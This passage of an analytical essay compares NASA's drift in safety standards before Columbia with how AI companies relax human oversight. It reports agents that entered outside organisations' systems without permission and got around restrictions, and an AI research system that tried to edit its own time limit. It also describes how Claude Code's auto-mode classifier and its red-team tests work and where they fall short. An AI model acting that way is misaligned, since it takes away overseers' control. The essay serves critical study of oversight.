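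The loosening began in 1991, less than three years after flights resumed, when NASA set out to save 3 to 5% of the shuttle's budget each year, partly because of a perception that it had overreacted to the Rogers Commission. The number of NASA employees working on the shuttle fell from 3,781 in 1993 to 1,718 in 2002, while contractors took over more of the safety work. A committee under the former flight director Christopher Kraft reported in 1995 that the shuttle was "a mature and reliable system" that needed less NASA oversight. NASA's own safety advisory panel replied that this view "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps".

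People drew opposite conclusions from the shuttle's good safety record. Bryan O'Connor, who ran the programme at headquarters, opposed moving control back to Houston because NASA had gone ten years without a mishap under the existing arrangement. Kraft's committee thought the shuttle was mature enough to need fewer people watching it. O'Connor lost the argument and resigned.

The 87 safe flights between the two space shuttle accidents were not enough to show that the shuttle was safe. In 1989, a research office of the US Congress estimated a 1% to 3% chance of losing a shuttle on each flight. At 2%, there was a 17% chance that all 87 flights would return safely. By the second accident, NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, or about 1.8%, which is close to the middle of the estimated range.

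Vaughan puts more weight on the White House and Congress than on forgetting to explain why conditions at NASA deteriorated after the accident. They wanted an ambitious programme but kept its budget tight, and the shuttle's budget lost some 40% of its purchasing power over about a decade. Changes in staffing and authority that cost money every year were easy to cut, while the redesigned joint was already paid for. The usual explanation for such deterioration is that people forget as daily work draws them back to old habits, but Vaughan says nobody can know how far this applied at NASA.

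The changes may also have made people overconfident. Vaughan reports that many at NASA believed the agency had changed so much that the two accidents could have nothing in common, even while investigators were publicly pointing out the parallels.

These accounts have limits as evidence. According to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the Columbia report that compares the accidents, so the Board is not a fully independent check on her theory. Investigators also look back from a disaster, so they pay less attention to faults that engineers tolerated without harm and to accidents that the reforms after 1986 may have prevented. NASA also corrected at least one mistake without needing a disaster. By early 2000 its leaders had accepted that the staff cuts had gone too far and had begun hiring again.

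### Drift or justified revision

In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI agents in an essay quoted in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025). Rehberger argues that companies treat the output of language models as reliable although models don't consistently follow instructions. The danger is greatest with *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. In Rehberger's words, companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Because most actions turn out fine, they relax their guard or drop human oversight altogether.

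This was more a warning than a finding. Willison, who shares the worry, wondered whether anyone would care without headline-grabbing cases of real economic harm. A company that relaxes a rule may also be right to do so, just as a reviewer may be right to stop checking code that almost never contains a defect.

The two cases are easier to tell apart by the evidence people had when they relaxed the rule than by formal approval, because NASA formally approved every launch. Suppose two companies let an agent send emails without asking anyone, and both have good records. The first has used the agent for six months without a complaint. Only the second has looked for the failure it fears, by hiring people to trick the agent into sending confidential files, fixing what they found and then testing it against new tricks.

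A clean record is especially weak evidence that an agent is safe from attackers. The timing of cold weather does not depend on how much damage it would do, but an attacker may wait until the agent has access to something worth stealing. Six months without a known incident therefore show only that nobody has attacked, or that nobody has noticed an attack.

NASA's engineers compared each fault with the last one they had accepted, so they couldn't see how far they had moved from their original standard. A company can avoid this by comparing each new rule with the original one and deciding in advance what would make it go back, such as a certain number of misdirected emails. Without such a condition, a relaxed rule will probably stay relaxed.

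### Replacing the permission prompt

Anthropic's 2026 change to Claude Code is a good test case. From 14 August, new sessions on several subscription plans used "auto mode", in which an automated check reviews each action so the user doesn't have to approve it. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week.

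The check is a classifier, software that sorts actions into safe and unsafe. It looks for actions that are destructive or irreversible, or that affect things outside the user's working environment. When it blocks something, Claude usually tries a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval.

Anthropic gives two main reasons for the change. One is its evidence that people approve prompts without reading them and that the check catches more dangerous commands. The other is convenience, since an agent that doesn't stop to ask can work for hours on a large task.

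The new default is stricter for some users. Many had written rules that let the agent run almost anything, and auto mode does not apply the broadest of these. It is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A user who wants one of these actions done has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

Anthropic also looked for failures, which NASA often did not do. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and told Anthropic which ones got past the check. After Anthropic improved the check, Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks Anthropic had never seen. Overall, the share of attacks that got through fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic says these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so real sessions should contain far fewer such actions.

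In a prompt injection test by another company, Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without the check or any permission prompts, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, or about two in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models. The test suggests that these models are good at resisting these particular attacks, but it could hardly show what the check adds. The 720 attempts were also 72 scenarios repeated ten times, so the test was less varied than 720 different scenarios would have been.

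Anthropic compared the check with an average user, which is a low standard if users had stopped reading. This resembles NASA's mistake of judging each decision by the last one. The original promise was that a person would consider each risky action, and the check might look worse compared with a person who did. But most of Anthropic's paid testers approved a dangerous command even early in their sessions, so users may never have generally considered each risky action.

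Passi and Singh (2026) object more broadly in *The Oversight Fallacy* that companies treat the user as the safety mechanism without giving her the means to do the job. Their study of a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents was written before the default changed. To intervene usefully, they argue, the user needs to know what the system can do, see what it is doing, and have real control over it. A pause button doesn't help if she can't tell when to press it. This supports Anthropic's case against the old prompts, since a user who gets hundreds of requests rarely knows enough about each one.

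But Passi and Singh want designers to add friction at selected points, where a user can inspect or redirect the work before a small error becomes a serious one. Auto mode removes most of the friction, so the user sees fewer of the agent's decisions but may still get the blame when something goes wrong.

A classifier may not flag some failures as dangerous. Passi and Singh describe an AI system for scientific research that ran into a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have shortened the experiment. This edit destroys nothing and stays within the working environment, so a check for destructive or outside actions might well let it through. An ordinary user might have approved it too, but a scientist reading the plan could have objected.

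The fallback to manual approval brings the user in just after the agent has tried several risky things, and she may have watched little of what led up to them. This is close to the sudden takeover that worried Bainbridge.

The case for the October extension is weaker than the case for the August change because Anthropic's published results concern only Claude Code. The company says it used its findings to strengthen auto mode across all its products, but a person who asks Claude to sort her email faces different risks from a programmer who asks it to fix a test. If Anthropic extended the new default mainly because it worked for programmers, it used the risk accepted for programming as the standard for the different risks in other apps. It could address this by publishing the same tests for those apps.

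Anyone can switch back to approving each action, but probably few will, so that practice has not recovered. Anthropic has replaced it with something that may well be safer than what most users were doing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into the computer systems of outside organisations without permission. Both companies then paused some of their work. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving rewards.

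| Company | What it paused | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | After two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | 28 August |
| Anthropic | External cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier training environments | The pause in training lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI | All other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | When it is confident that it has additional safeguards |

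OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a post about its model GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the August pauses. The pause in the last row began in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), OpenAI traced it to an agent that got around a restriction on 20 September.

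Some restrictions outlasted the August pauses. OpenAI released Astra in September but limited its full cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, promised in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release a newer model in October because, in tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was allowed to do. NASA, by contrast, halted its flights after a disaster.

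The September pause came less than four weeks after OpenAI restarted its largest training run. OpenAI's new safeguards may have been too weak, or it may have become better at noticing incidents and quicker to act on them. The announcements fit either explanation. It is also too early to say whether the stricter rules will last, because these companies had been working under them for only a few weeks. NASA began cutting costs more than two years after it resumed flights.

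Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and when to start again. Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it dropped this pledge in February. Competition could weaken a voluntary rule much as tight budgets weakened NASA's, since a company that pauses alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

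### Writing oversight into law

A law is harder for a single company to relax. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system. Most uses of a coding agent are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 would not normally have required Anthropic to keep its permission prompts.

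Article 14's warning about automation bias is unusual in a law, but awareness may not achieve much, given what Parasuraman and Manzey found about training and instructions. An employer could warn its overseers every year and still have some who approve whatever they see. A requirement to measure how many planted errors they catch would be more demanding, but Article 14 does not include one.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, argues that because unused skills fade, a law can guarantee that a person has the chance to intervene but not that she still knows when she should. It therefore suggests that rules should require overseers to demonstrate that they can override the system. It offers no evidence that oversight under the Act has weakened in this way.

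Regulators have some experience of looking past formal compliance. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that a machine makes alone if they significantly affect someone. As the World Economic Forum notes, regulators have said that a company can't avoid this rule by having someone sign off on the machine's decisions. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to judge the case. NASA's safety office shows why authority matters, because it existed for years without the powers the Rogers Commission had wanted for it.

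Legal deadlines can also be postponed. The EU's duties for most high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment took effect on 27 July, moving them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. The European Commission had argued that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which is a reasonable ground for delay.

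The delay still causes a problem if habits form as early as Tyre and Orlikowski found. A bank that introduced an AI system for credit decisions in the summer of 2026 will have used it for well over a year before Article 14 applies. By then its staff will have settled how closely they check the system's recommendations, and the bank will have to change an established routine to comply.
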